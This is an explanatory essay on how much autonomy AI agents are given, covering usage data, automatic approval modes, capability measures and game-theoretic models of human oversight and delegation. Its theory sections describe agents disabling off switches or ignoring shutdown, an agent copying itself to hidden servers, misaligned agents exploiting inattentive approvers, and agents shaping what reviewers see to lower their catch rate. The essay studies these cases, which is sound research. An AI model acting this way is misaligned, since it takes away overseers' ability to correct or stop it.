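# Giving AI systems more autonomy: effects on capability development and human control

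## What autonomy means and how much of it AI agents are given

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it run code, send messages or make purchases, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Most current agents are built around a large language model, which reads the state of a task, picks an action, reads the result and picks the next action. Software engineers adopted agents first and now use products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write, test and fix programs. People in sales, finance and customer service have begun to try agents too.

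Someone has to decide how much an AI agent can do before it must ask for permission. An agent allowed to do more may finish more work while its users attend to other things, but they also see less of what it does and may learn of a mistake only after it has caused damage. Arguments about this tradeoff often confuse what an agent is able to do, what it is allowed to do and what damage it could cause.

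### The basic terms

Suppose customers of a small web shop get an error at the checkout when they enter a discount code. The owner asks an agent to fix this. The agent can read and edit the shop's code, run tests and, if she permits it, put the new version on the live site.

An agent's *capability* is what it can do when allowed to try. If it can find and fix the fault unaided, it has that capability even when the owner doesn't let it touch anything. Its *autonomy* is how far it acts without her direction or approval. An agent that could rebuild the whole checkout but must ask before it changes a file has a lot of capability and very little autonomy. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) call autonomy in this sense "decision autonomy", the ability to implement decisions without human oversight. They find the same idea in the European Union's AI Act and in guidance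 from the American standards institute NIST.

*Stakes* are how bad the worst reachable outcome is, counting its severity, how far it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. A scale from 0 to 10 in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) illustrates the range. Overwriting a scratch file on one's own machine scores 0, deleting rows from a database that customers depend on scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. If the agent works on a test copy of the shop, the stakes are low because a few errors do little harm and the owner can repair them. If the same agent is connected to the live order database without a backup, the stakes are high because a single wrong command can do grave or irreversible harm, even though its task is no harder.

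*Human oversight* means people watching, checking and approving what a system does, as when a shop's owner reads each change an agent makes to the website before it goes live. *Human control* is people's power to stop, correct or replace the system. Oversight helps people keep control but does not guarantee it. An owner who can watch every step but has no way to halt the agent and no backup to restore has oversight but hardly any control. *Loss of control* means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is very difficult or impossible. A small-scale example would be an agent that had copied itself, with working passwords, to servers that neither the shop's owner nor the agent's developer could find.

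### Wider actions, longer runs, chosen goals

The owner can give the agent more autonomy in three ways. She can let it take more kinds of action, such as publishing the repaired code as well as writing it. She can let it run longer between checkpoints, where an agent must wait for a person to approve or decide. Or she can let it choose goals, for example by asking for higher sales this month instead of a working discount code.

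These grants need not go together. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers let it operate without the user, and agency as its capacity to act intentionally, which increases with more tools. In the essay's example, an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day in the background has high autonomy and low agency, while an agent with many tools that keeps stopping for advice has the reverse. The distinction is useful even under a broader definition of autonomy, because the calculator agent can do little harm however long it runs. Giving the web-shop agent the password to the live site increases its agency, and telling it that it may use the password without asking increases its autonomy.

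Product makers have put much of their recent effort into longer runs. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists features of both Claude Code and Codex for scheduled, background and parallel work. At the most autonomous end of his scale, an orchestrating agent turns a backlog of tasks into continuous work, and a person steps in only when something fails.

People have been slower to let agents decide what to do than how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, list the meaningful decisions in each and assign every decision to the person or to Claude, the model that runs the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each instruction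 led to about ten actions on average. The average was about eight where the user kept more than 80% of the execution decisions and about sixteen where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, so agents that make more of the decisions also tend to take more actions per instruction. Planning in this sense is much narrower than choosing goals, since an agent can decide how to test a discount code without deciding whether the shop should offer discounts.

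### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues classify agents by what the user still has to do. They compare five user roles using the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, and keep the model, its tools and its environment fixed.

When the owner is the *operator*, she does the job and the agent helps on demand. She opens the error log, decides to look in the discount module and starts editing. The agent explains a function when she asks and offers to complete a line, but it doesn't carry out a suggestion until she agrees. The essay recommends this arrangement for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and for people who want to learn the skill.

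As a *collaborator*, she shares the planning and the work with the agent. The agent drafts a list of steps, and she strikes one out and keeps the database work for herself. They work at the same time and can see each other's changes. If the agent gets stuck on a failing test, she can take over that task at any time.

When she is a *consultant*, the agent leads. It plans and carries out the repair, and asks her about things it cannot know, such as whether two discounts may apply to the same order. She can pause it and request changes, but she may not be able to edit the work directly or take over. She influences the work through messages that the agent has to interpret.

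An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires her approval. The agent decides on its own how to handle double discounts, rewrites the module, runs the tests and asks whether to publish. Feng and colleagues think this suits work with many small decisions where errors do little harm. They also warn that a bored approver may approve requests without checking them properly, and that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with those of its user, might exploit her inattention. Another difficulty is that the agent must recognise a consequential action before it can ask about it.

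Finally, as an *observer*, she can only read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off-switch. The agent finds the fault, repairs it and publishes the result. If the hosting service rejects the upload, the agent looks for another way. Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of such agents outweigh the benefits in most cases, because simple errors compound over many steps with nobody to catch them. They allow exceptions for closed test environments and for material so complex that a human's intervention would make the result worse. The off-switch only stops further actions and does not restore orders the agent has already deleted.

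### Is autonomy a design decision?

Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a deliberate design decision, separate from an agent's capability and the environment in which it works. The agent in all five versions of the story could therefore be the same software with the same skills. A strong agent may be required to consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. In safety testing, several AI companies treat a model's ability to complete certain tasks alone, such as earning money, as a warning sign. The essay argues that an agent that fails to earn money alone but succeeds once a user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that needs no click.

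Autonomy does seem separate from capability when a developer wants to hold an agent back, since the developer can always make it ask people more often than its skill requires. But capability limits how much autonomy an agent can use, since permission to repair a checkout is useless to an agent that cannot find the fault. The test that Feng and colleagues propose for an agent's level of autonomy shows how hard the two are to distinguish. In their "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a chosen success threshold, a person gives it progressively more help, from approvals to consultation and so on, until it reaches the threshold. The least help it needs determines its level. An agent can therefore get the same low level either because its designers made it wait for people or because it was too weak to finish without them.

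Users and the model also help determine how much autonomy an agent has. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes autonomy as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". The product has a default setting, users change it, and the model sometimes stops to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The paper warns that Claude Code may still stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

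An outsider can inspect the code around the model. Cihon and colleagues use that code to score an agent's autonomy without running it, which is cheaper than a live test and avoids the risk that the agent does harm during one. They rate five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two concern impact: the actions the agent can take, from conversation only to running arbitrary code, and its environment, from a restricted container to open access to the internet and the local machine. The other three concern oversight: whether the sequence of steps is fixed in advance, when the agent consults a person (always, only about when to stop, or never), and whether anyone can see what it is doing.

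Three raters applied the scheme to ten applications built on AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Eight of the ten reached the highest level for actions, seven never consulted the user, and all kept at least some logs. The raters' overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.64. Agreement was lowest for actions, at 0.30, because developers can add their own tools that the framework's settings do not reveal. The count of eight in ten is therefore less reliable than the other counts.

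Feng and colleagues object that one cannot tell from code how an agent and its user interact, and Cihon and colleagues concede much of this. They ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools, and answer that it depends on which actions come before the approval. A person may also be formally "in the loop" of one agent while a dozen sub-agents work without her. The pilot's most practical finding is that most application developers kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, though one project, Composio, consistently switched off the protective container.

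### How much autonomy users gave in practice

The best source so far for evidence on behaviour is the usage study that Anthropic published in February 2026. The first part covers Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions and measure the length of each turn. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The second part covers a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) from the public interface through which customers build their own agents. These calls come from thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot link them into sessions.

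The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed. Only the very longest turns got longer. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic guesses that the mix of tasks changed because the user base doubled and people returned from holiday projects to office work.

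More experienced users gave the agent full automatic approval more often, from roughly 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. They also interrupted it more often, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. The researchers interpret both trends as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble, which is plausible and fits a tool whose output users can test. But they note that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and that some of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect users eventually changing a setting, since the product asked for approval by default at that time.

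On the public interface, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A model assigned these labels. When the researchers checked them by hand, the model was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes labeled a human as involved when none was. The 73% is therefore an upper bound. Involvement fell as tasks grew harder, from 87% of calls on minimal-complexity tasks to 67% on high-complexity ones. The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample, and it doesn't measure how severe the worst of them were.

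The researchers also had Claude rate the risk and autonomy of the calls from 1 to 10, then averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. Routine system monitoring scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Only a few groups scored high on both. The most alarming of these involved stealing access keys through disguised backdoors. The researchers believe that many such cases were security tests, but they could not distinguish tests from real use.

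These findings cover only one company's customers and rely on labels produced by the company's own model. Software work accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. The sample counts calls, not deployments, so an agent that edits a file two hundred times counts two hundred times as much as one that sends a single payment. The pattern could be quite different outside software, because code is easy to run and check, while checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance can take as much expertise as doing it.

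### The move to automatic approval

The version of Claude Code in the February study asked by default for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, and users approved 93% of those requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). The engineers worried about approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions in a row. Anthropic reported that by August the approval rate was 97%, although users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Users apparently still exercised judgment over the plans, but much less over each step.

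Many users had stopped approving steps altogether. According to the same August article, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let certain commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules were broad. For instance, a rule that allows any Python program to run in practice allows nearly anything.

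Anthropic responded by making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In this mode a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's reasons for the change include increased output among teams that adopted the mode and an experiment in which human testers seldom caught a dangerous command.

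The change has spread since. In late October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on these plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the current documentation, makes auto mode the built-in starting point for terminal sessions and for the code editor VS Code from version 2.1.283 onwards, where earlier versions limited it to certain plans, and Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, reported in late November that it had become the default on every plan. The documentation describes six settings:

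| Permission mode | What the agent may do without asking a person |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in its working folders, and a few other harmless actions |
| Accept edits | Also edit files and run common file commands |
| Plan | Read files, and run commands that the classifier approves where auto mode is available |
| Auto | Everything, subject to the classifier's checks |
| Don't ask | Read files in its working folders and use pre-approved tools; the product refuses most other requests |
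| Bypass permissions | Everything, with a few exceptions |

Even the last mode normally pauses for a person's approval before certain deletions of critical folders, and rules that forbid an action apply in every mode. Anthropic recommends bypassing permissions only inside isolated containers and virtual machines, so the figure of 25% of sessions seems high. The August article does not report how many of those sessions were isolated in this way.

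Auto mode gives agents more autonomy in the sense used here, which is acting without *human* direction or approval. A model does most of the approving, and a person sees only the exceptions. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the user has moved from approver towards observer. Auto mode is stricter than a bypass, though, and may well stop more mistakes than a tired human would. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves.

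### The time horizon

Permissions and usage records show how much autonomy agents get. To judge how much they could handle, people usually turn to a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A METR team that included Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) defined the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in the time skilled humans typically need for it, that a model completes half the time. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, had models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the successes and failures. With *t* for the human time a task takes and *h* for the model's horizon, the curve has the form

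P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.

In that first paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally, because the set contains few very long tasks, human times for those are often guesses, and the best models already solve nearly everything in it. The estimate is good evidence that the horizon has moved from under an hour to many hours, but it is too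 imprecise to show whether the right value is eight hours or thirty, and later models are even harder to measure.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling of the horizon need not mean steady progress in ability.

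METR revised the measure again on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. The post's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse at work that calls for judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

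### Could models handle more autonomy than they get?

Anthropic's February study concluded that models could handle more autonomy than they were given, and called the gap a "deployment overhang". The longest turns had lengthened smoothly across several model releases. If capability alone had driven this growth, the turns should have jumped in length at each release, so the study inferred that users were drawing on ability the models already had. It also compared METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes.

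That comparison is weak, and the study itself warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR's five hours is the time a person would need for the task, while the 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. If an agent worked about seven times as fast as a person, it would finish a five-hour task in roughly 42 minutes, and the apparent gap would vanish. The conditions also differ. METR's tasks involve no human interaction and no real consequences, and its horizon is the task length at which the model fails half the time, a failure rate few people would accept from an agent left to run their shop unsupervised. A median turn of 45 seconds does not show that users are withholding autonomy either, because most of them may have asked for something small.

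The smooth growth is better evidence, but Anthropic notes that it could also have other causes, such as product improvements and users taking on more ambitious tasks. The company's internal data come closest to a real test. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the models were also improving over that period, and a better model needs less correction whether or not its predecessor could have handled more autonomy than it was given. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the same model on the same tasks under different permissions.

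Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage far shorter tasks in real research work than METR's chart would suggest. He attributes part of the difference to benchmarks needing tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, which are tidier than ordinary work. If he is right, much of the autonomy that appears unused is autonomy the models could never have handled outside the test. However, his data and Anthropic's come from different companies, and he notes that Anthropic has not published comparable detail, so the two accounts cannot be compared directly.

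On balance, the claim looks believable for a limited class of work. In early 2026, people using agents on code with good tests and easy backups were probably approving more steps by hand than the models' reliability required, and the change of default in August has presumably removed some of those unneeded approvals. For work where nobody can check the result quickly, neither the turn lengths nor the time horizon gives much reason to think models are being held back.

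## When it pays to leave a decision to the system

Even a reliable agent is sometimes wrong, so its user has to decide which of its actions are worth checking. Suppose the web-shop agent has finished its repair and can either publish it or ask the owner first. Asking takes up her time, and it helps only if she would notice a bad repair. Computer scientists and economists have built simple mathematical models of this choice.

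### The off-switch game

The best-known model comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which examines when a machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't reach the goal once it is switched off. In the paper's game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what she wants. It is considering one action, worth *u* to her, where *u* is negative if the action would harm her. She knows *u*, but the robot has only a probability for each value *u* might take.

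The robot has three choices. If it acts at once, the expected value is E[u], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. It can also propose the action and wait. A rational person then allows the action when *u* is positive and presses the off switch when *u* is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)]. This is never less than the better of the other two:

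E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

Suppose publishing the repair gains the shop 1 with probability 0.99 and loses it 50 with probability 0.01. Acting at once is worth 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49. Waiting for an owner who knows whether the repair is good is worth 0.99, since she allows the good repair and stops the bad one. The result also applies to choices that don't involve off switches. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) points out that the game describes any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a human.

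The result needs a competent overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. To study less extreme cases, they assume that the person makes more mistakes when less is at stake, and that the robot's beliefs about *u* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is then

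Δ = σ² E[π′(u)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(u) is the probability that she allows an action worth *u*, π′(u) is the rate at which that probability rises with *u*, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on whether the action is good. The second is what it would expect to lose if her overruling were unrelated to the action's value. Waiting is better when the robot is unsure and her answers are informative. If the robot is certain that the action is good, it does better to act at once whenever there is any chance that she will mistakenly say no.

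A designer could make the robot defer more by making it less sure of itself than the evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also conclude that an overconfident agent is hard to correct.

Always asking first is also the best policy only if questions don't burden the person answering them. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would hardly ever do anything unwanted, but it would demand so much attention that it would be useless. When questions are a burden, the best policy is sometimes to act without asking, even if the robot is a little unsure.

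### A threshold for review

A simple model can include both the mistakes and the cost. Suppose an action loses *L* if it goes wrong, which happens with probability *p*, and otherwise gains *G*. A reviewer stops a share *h* of the bad actions, which makes them worth 0, and allows all the good ones. Each review costs *c*.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act without review | (1 − p)G − pL |
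| Act after review | (1 − p)G − p(1 − h)L − c |
| Decline the task | 0 |

Subtracting the first row from the second shows that review pays when

p · h · L > c

The left side is the average loss that review prevents. Review is therefore worth more when failures are likely or severe, and worth little when the reviewer misses most of them.

Suppose the gain is 1, the chance of failure is 0.01 and a review costs 0.02. Without review, the task is worth doing if 0.99 − 0.01L is above zero, which is true for any loss L below 99. With review, the limit is 97/(1 − *h*), which depends heavily on the catch rate *h*. Tests of oversight have found catch rates of 0.136 for people and 0.89 for an automated check. The table shows the best choice at each size of loss.

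| Share of bad cases caught | Best to act without review | Best to review | Best to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.136 | L below about 15 | L from 15 to about 112 | L above about 112 |
| 0.89 | L below about 2.2 | L from 2.2 to about 882 | L above about 882 |

The weak reviewer is worth having over a fairly wide range of possible losses, but she adds little. At a loss of 50, the task is worth 0.49 without review, 0.54 with the weak reviewer and about 0.92 with the strong one. More importantly, the weak reviewer raises the largest acceptable loss only from 99 to about 112. If an owner approves every command her agent runs on the live order database but catches only one bad command in seven, she has barely changed which jobs are worth doing, though she may think she has made a dangerous job acceptable. For a possible loss of 500, she would do better to decline the task or have the agent work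 on a copy.

Real reviewers also block good actions. The model of Wängberg and colleagues allows for this by giving the human one error rate for good actions and another for bad ones, though in their game asking is free. If the reviewer wrongly stops a share *f* of the good actions, the condition for review becomes

p · h · L > c + (1 − p) · f · G

In the example, a weak reviewer who blocks 5% of good actions is worth consulting only if the loss is at least about 51, and above about 107 the task is no longer worth doing. If she blocks more than about 12% of good actions, reviewing is never the best choice, whatever the loss. At that rate, she blocks good actions nearly as often as bad ones, so her decisions are close to random.

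So far every action has had the same chance of failure. In practice, an agent whose actions fail 1% of the time on average might take routine actions 95% of the time, which fail once in a thousand times, and risky ones 5% of the time, which fail about 18% of the time. With a loss of 20 and the weak reviewer (and no false alarms), reviewing everything gains 0.007 per action. Reviewing only the risky actions gains about 0.024, more than three times as much, and requires 95% fewer reviews. It is therefore better for the agent to ask only about risky actions than to ask every time, provided that it or some other program can recognise them.

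*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies how an agent might learn when to act alone and when to ask a human. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can intervene only if the agent has asked. The first test used a simulated grid with lava on the agent's usual route. The simulated human knew nothing about the goal and only picked random moves that avoided the lava. Even so, the agent learned to ask near the lava and act alone elsewhere, and it finished the task without touching the lava. The second test used realistic tool-use tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, with one language model playing the agent and another playing the human. Safety violations also fell in this test, but neither test involved real people.

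They also prove that, under certain conditions, an increase in autonomy that benefits the agent cannot harm the human. One condition is that asking lowers the agent's payoff. Another is that the game has a "potential", a single function that rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes behaviour. A game in which both players receive the same reward has this property. The guarantee thus holds where the designer has already tied the agent's interests to the human's. Overman and Bayati present the conditions as specifications for a designer to meet and don't show that any existing agent meets them.

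### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The person in the off-switch game knows everything relevant, but the owner of a web shop may not understand the code she approves. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the person lacks relevant information, it can be a mistake for the system to ask every time, even if she is perfectly rational and has unlimited time.

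In one example, a user wants an agent to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Suitable code scores 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system fails without crashing the computer, for a loss of 1, while new code on the old system crashes it, for a loss of 5. Refusing to run the code scores 0. If the agent always asks permission without saying which code it has, she refuses on the old system and agrees on the new one, for an average of 1. If the agent instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. If the agent could tell her which code it has, she would allow only code that suits her system, and the average would be 2.

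If one side knows everything the other knows, it can safely make the decision alone. When each side knows something the other doesn't, more information for the human doesn't always mean more deference from the agent. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which giving the human more information, or the agent less, makes it optimal for the agent to defer less often. Even so, better information never lowers the best achievable payoff.

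*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a case in which a question fails because the person doesn't know why the agent is asking. A warehouse robot senses that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, so the fast grasp it was about to make would topple the stack. The grasp is worth −840 when the bracket is damaged and 430 when it is sound. The floor operator can't see the bracket and puts the probability of damage at 0.30, so she values the grasp at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100 and change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls.

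If both understood that the robot asks only when it has seen a hazard, the operator would stop the grasp. The robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to her wanting a damaged rack left alone. Asking would still prevent an expected loss of 0.5 × 840 = 420 at a cost of 100. This comparison has the same form as p · h · L > c. Her catch rate thus depends partly on what a request means to her. If an agent asks about everything, she can't infer from a request that anything is wrong.

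### Obeying and second-guessing

A person may also give a bad order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses past orders to infer what the person wants, then does whatever seems best for her. Suppose the shop's owner has sent hundreds of small parcels by the cheapest post and one day selects express delivery for a pair of socks. An obedient agent pays for express, while one that infers her preferences may decide that she clicked the wrong button.

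They measure the benefit of second-guessing by the "autonomy advantage", the expected difference between the value of the robot's choice and the value of the order:

Δ = E[R(robot's choice) − R(order)]

The advantage Δ is zero by definition for a robot that blindly obeys, since its choice is the order. Milli and colleagues prove that the advantage is never negative for an ideal robot with a correct model of the person, and that it is positive if she sometimes errs, because many orders together reveal more about her preferences than one does. In simulations, the advantage eventually grew larger when the person made more mistakes, but it took longer to appear because her orders were poorer evidence of what she wanted.

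Leaving a decision to the robot can turn out worse than having it obey when its model of the owner's preferences leaves something out. In the shop, the agent may consider only price and speed, while the owner chose express because the customer had complained about a late parcel. The agent then mistakes her instruction for an error, and correcting it loses the customer. In the simulations, robots that lacked some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and they could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still kept an advantage in the end. Designers should therefore err on the side of including too many features.

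Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, finds the same weakness in the off-switch argument. The robot accepts shutdown because it treats the command as evidence about what is valuable. If its model of value contains an error, it may stop treating the command that way and lose its reason to comply. Carey argues for systems that would obey a shutdown command even if only one small, verified module worked correctly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a design that doesn't rely on the agent's uncertainty alone. The agent has separate goals, with deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness and low impact ranked strictly above the task reward, so no amount of task reward can outweigh deference. The agent still has to learn what deference means, and the paper's safety bounds depend on how accurately it does so.

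Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders, ten in their simulations, and checks whether its method of inferring preferences would have led it to the same actions. With an adequate model, it should agree with nearly all of these orders. If it often disagrees, its model probably lacks something and it should go on obeying. In the simulations, this improved the results when features were missing and did little harm otherwise. They advise building robots that err on the side of obedience for now. But their setup limits rewards and treats each round as independent, so it provides little evidence about a single wrong act of disobedience that nobody can undo.

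### Delegation in organisations

Economists have studied a similar problem in firms. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. In its model, a superior and a subordinate must choose among several projects, some of them harmful. Each can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. The two may prefer different projects. The superior gets a value *B* from her own preferred project, but only a share *a* of *B* from the subordinate's.

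If she keeps the right to decide, she picks her favourite whenever she is informed. When she is uninformed and he is informed, she approves his proposal, because choosing blindly would be worse. He then has real authority although she could overrule him. With *m* as her chance of finding out and *s* as his, her expected value, before the cost of her effort, is

mB + (1 − m) · s · aB if she keeps the right to decide

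s · aB + (1 − s) · mB if she delegates it

Delegation also changes *m* and *s*, giving the superior less control but more initiative from her subordinate. While she has authority, his effort matters to him only when she is uninformed. Once she can't overrule him, he has more reason to investigate, so *s* rises, and she has less reason to, so *m* falls.

Suppose, for illustration, that *B* is 10 and that delegation raises *s* from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowers *m* from 0.5 to 0.3. If *a* is 0.6, keeping the decision is worth 6.2 and delegating it is worth 5.4, so she should keep it. If *a* is 0.9, keeping it is worth 6.8 and delegating it is worth 7.8, so she should delegate. Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to delegate decisions that matter little to them or on which they trust the subordinate. They also note that full delegation may be a bad idea if the subordinate could sometimes impose a very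 harmful decision.

Only part of this applies to AI agents. The argument about initiative assumes that a subordinate works less hard when his superior may overrule him. A language model's effort depends mainly on its training, its instructions and how much computing time the user pays for, so an approval step needn't reduce that effort in the same way. Frequent approvals can still limit how much the model investigates by interrupting its work. The argument about control applies more directly. A superior with too many subordinates or too little time approves proposals she hasn't examined, and so does a user whose agents send her more requests than she can read.

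Aghion and Tirole also describe a compromise, in which the subordinate acts without approval and the superior can stop him later. Stopping him causes some loss, so she intervenes only when she discovers that letting the decision stand would cause a larger one. Similarly, a web-shop owner can let the agent publish its repairs and restore yesterday's version if orders stop coming in. This saves her most of the reviews, but it works only for actions that she can reverse.

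### What the models leave out

Calculating the review threshold requires knowing *p*, but the probability of a rare failure is hard to estimate, and the result is very sensitive to it. If the agent in the example fails once in 1,000 times, letting it act without review is worthwhile for potential losses of up to 999. If it fails once in 50 times, the limit is 49. After a few weeks without a failure, the owner might still be unable to tell these two agents apart.

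Losses in the models also have an upper limit. For a possible loss of 100,000, a reviewer in the example would have to catch more than 99.9% of bad cases for the task to be worth doing. If the loss has no limit, the reviewer would have to catch every failure. An average is also a poor guide when one failure ends the business, because the owner can't make up the loss with later gains. In that case, lowering the chance of failure and limiting the damage in advance matter more than a slightly better reviewer.

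Errors may share a cause. If a thousand shops use the same agent and its failures are independent, about ten repairs in a thousand go wrong, and the shops' hosting company can deal with them one at a time. If all the failures come from one flaw, there may be a 1% chance that every shop fails on the same day. The expected number of failures is the same, but the hosting company may be unable to restore a thousand shops at once. Shared causes also weaken review. In the example, suppose the owner added a second check that also caught 89% of bad cases and cost another 0.02. If the two checks missed cases independently, the largest acceptable loss would rise from 882 to about 7,850. If they missed exactly the same cases, it would fall slightly, to about 864, because the owner would be paying for a check that caught nothing new.

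Most of these models also cover only one agent and one decision. Freedman and Gleave show that an agent with 99 rounds left may ignore a shutdown command because it expects to find something useful to do in a later round. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", removes this incentive. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether agents remain willing to defer when several of them interact. They might not if a rival's agent could act first, since waiting for approval would then put them at a disadvantage that a lone agent doesn't face.

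Perhaps the most serious simplification is that *h* is fixed. The agent usually writes the request that the reviewer reads and chooses which test results to show her, so it can affect how likely she is to notice a problem, even if it isn't hostile. Garber and colleagues cite earlier work in which an assistant that shares the human's goals can still have a reason to tamper with what the human observes, and other work in which training on human ratings leads a system to make flawed work look good. An agent trained to win approval could lower the catch rate while raising the approval rate, and an owner who counted only approvals would conclude that the agent had improved.

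## What fewer human checks do to useful output

Removing checkpoints saves the minutes a person spends reading and the minutes or hours an agent spends waiting, but it also lets the agent build on mistakes the person might have caught. Whether useful output rises depends on which effect is larger and whether anyone can use the extra work.

### Less waiting and more agents per person

Suppose the web-shop agent works for 10 minutes before each checkpoint, and the owner takes 5 minutes to notice and answer its request. The agent then works two-thirds of the time. If she lets it run for 40 minutes between checkpoints, it works 89% of the time and gets a third more done. Even if it never had to wait, it would get only 50% more done than with the 10-minute runs.

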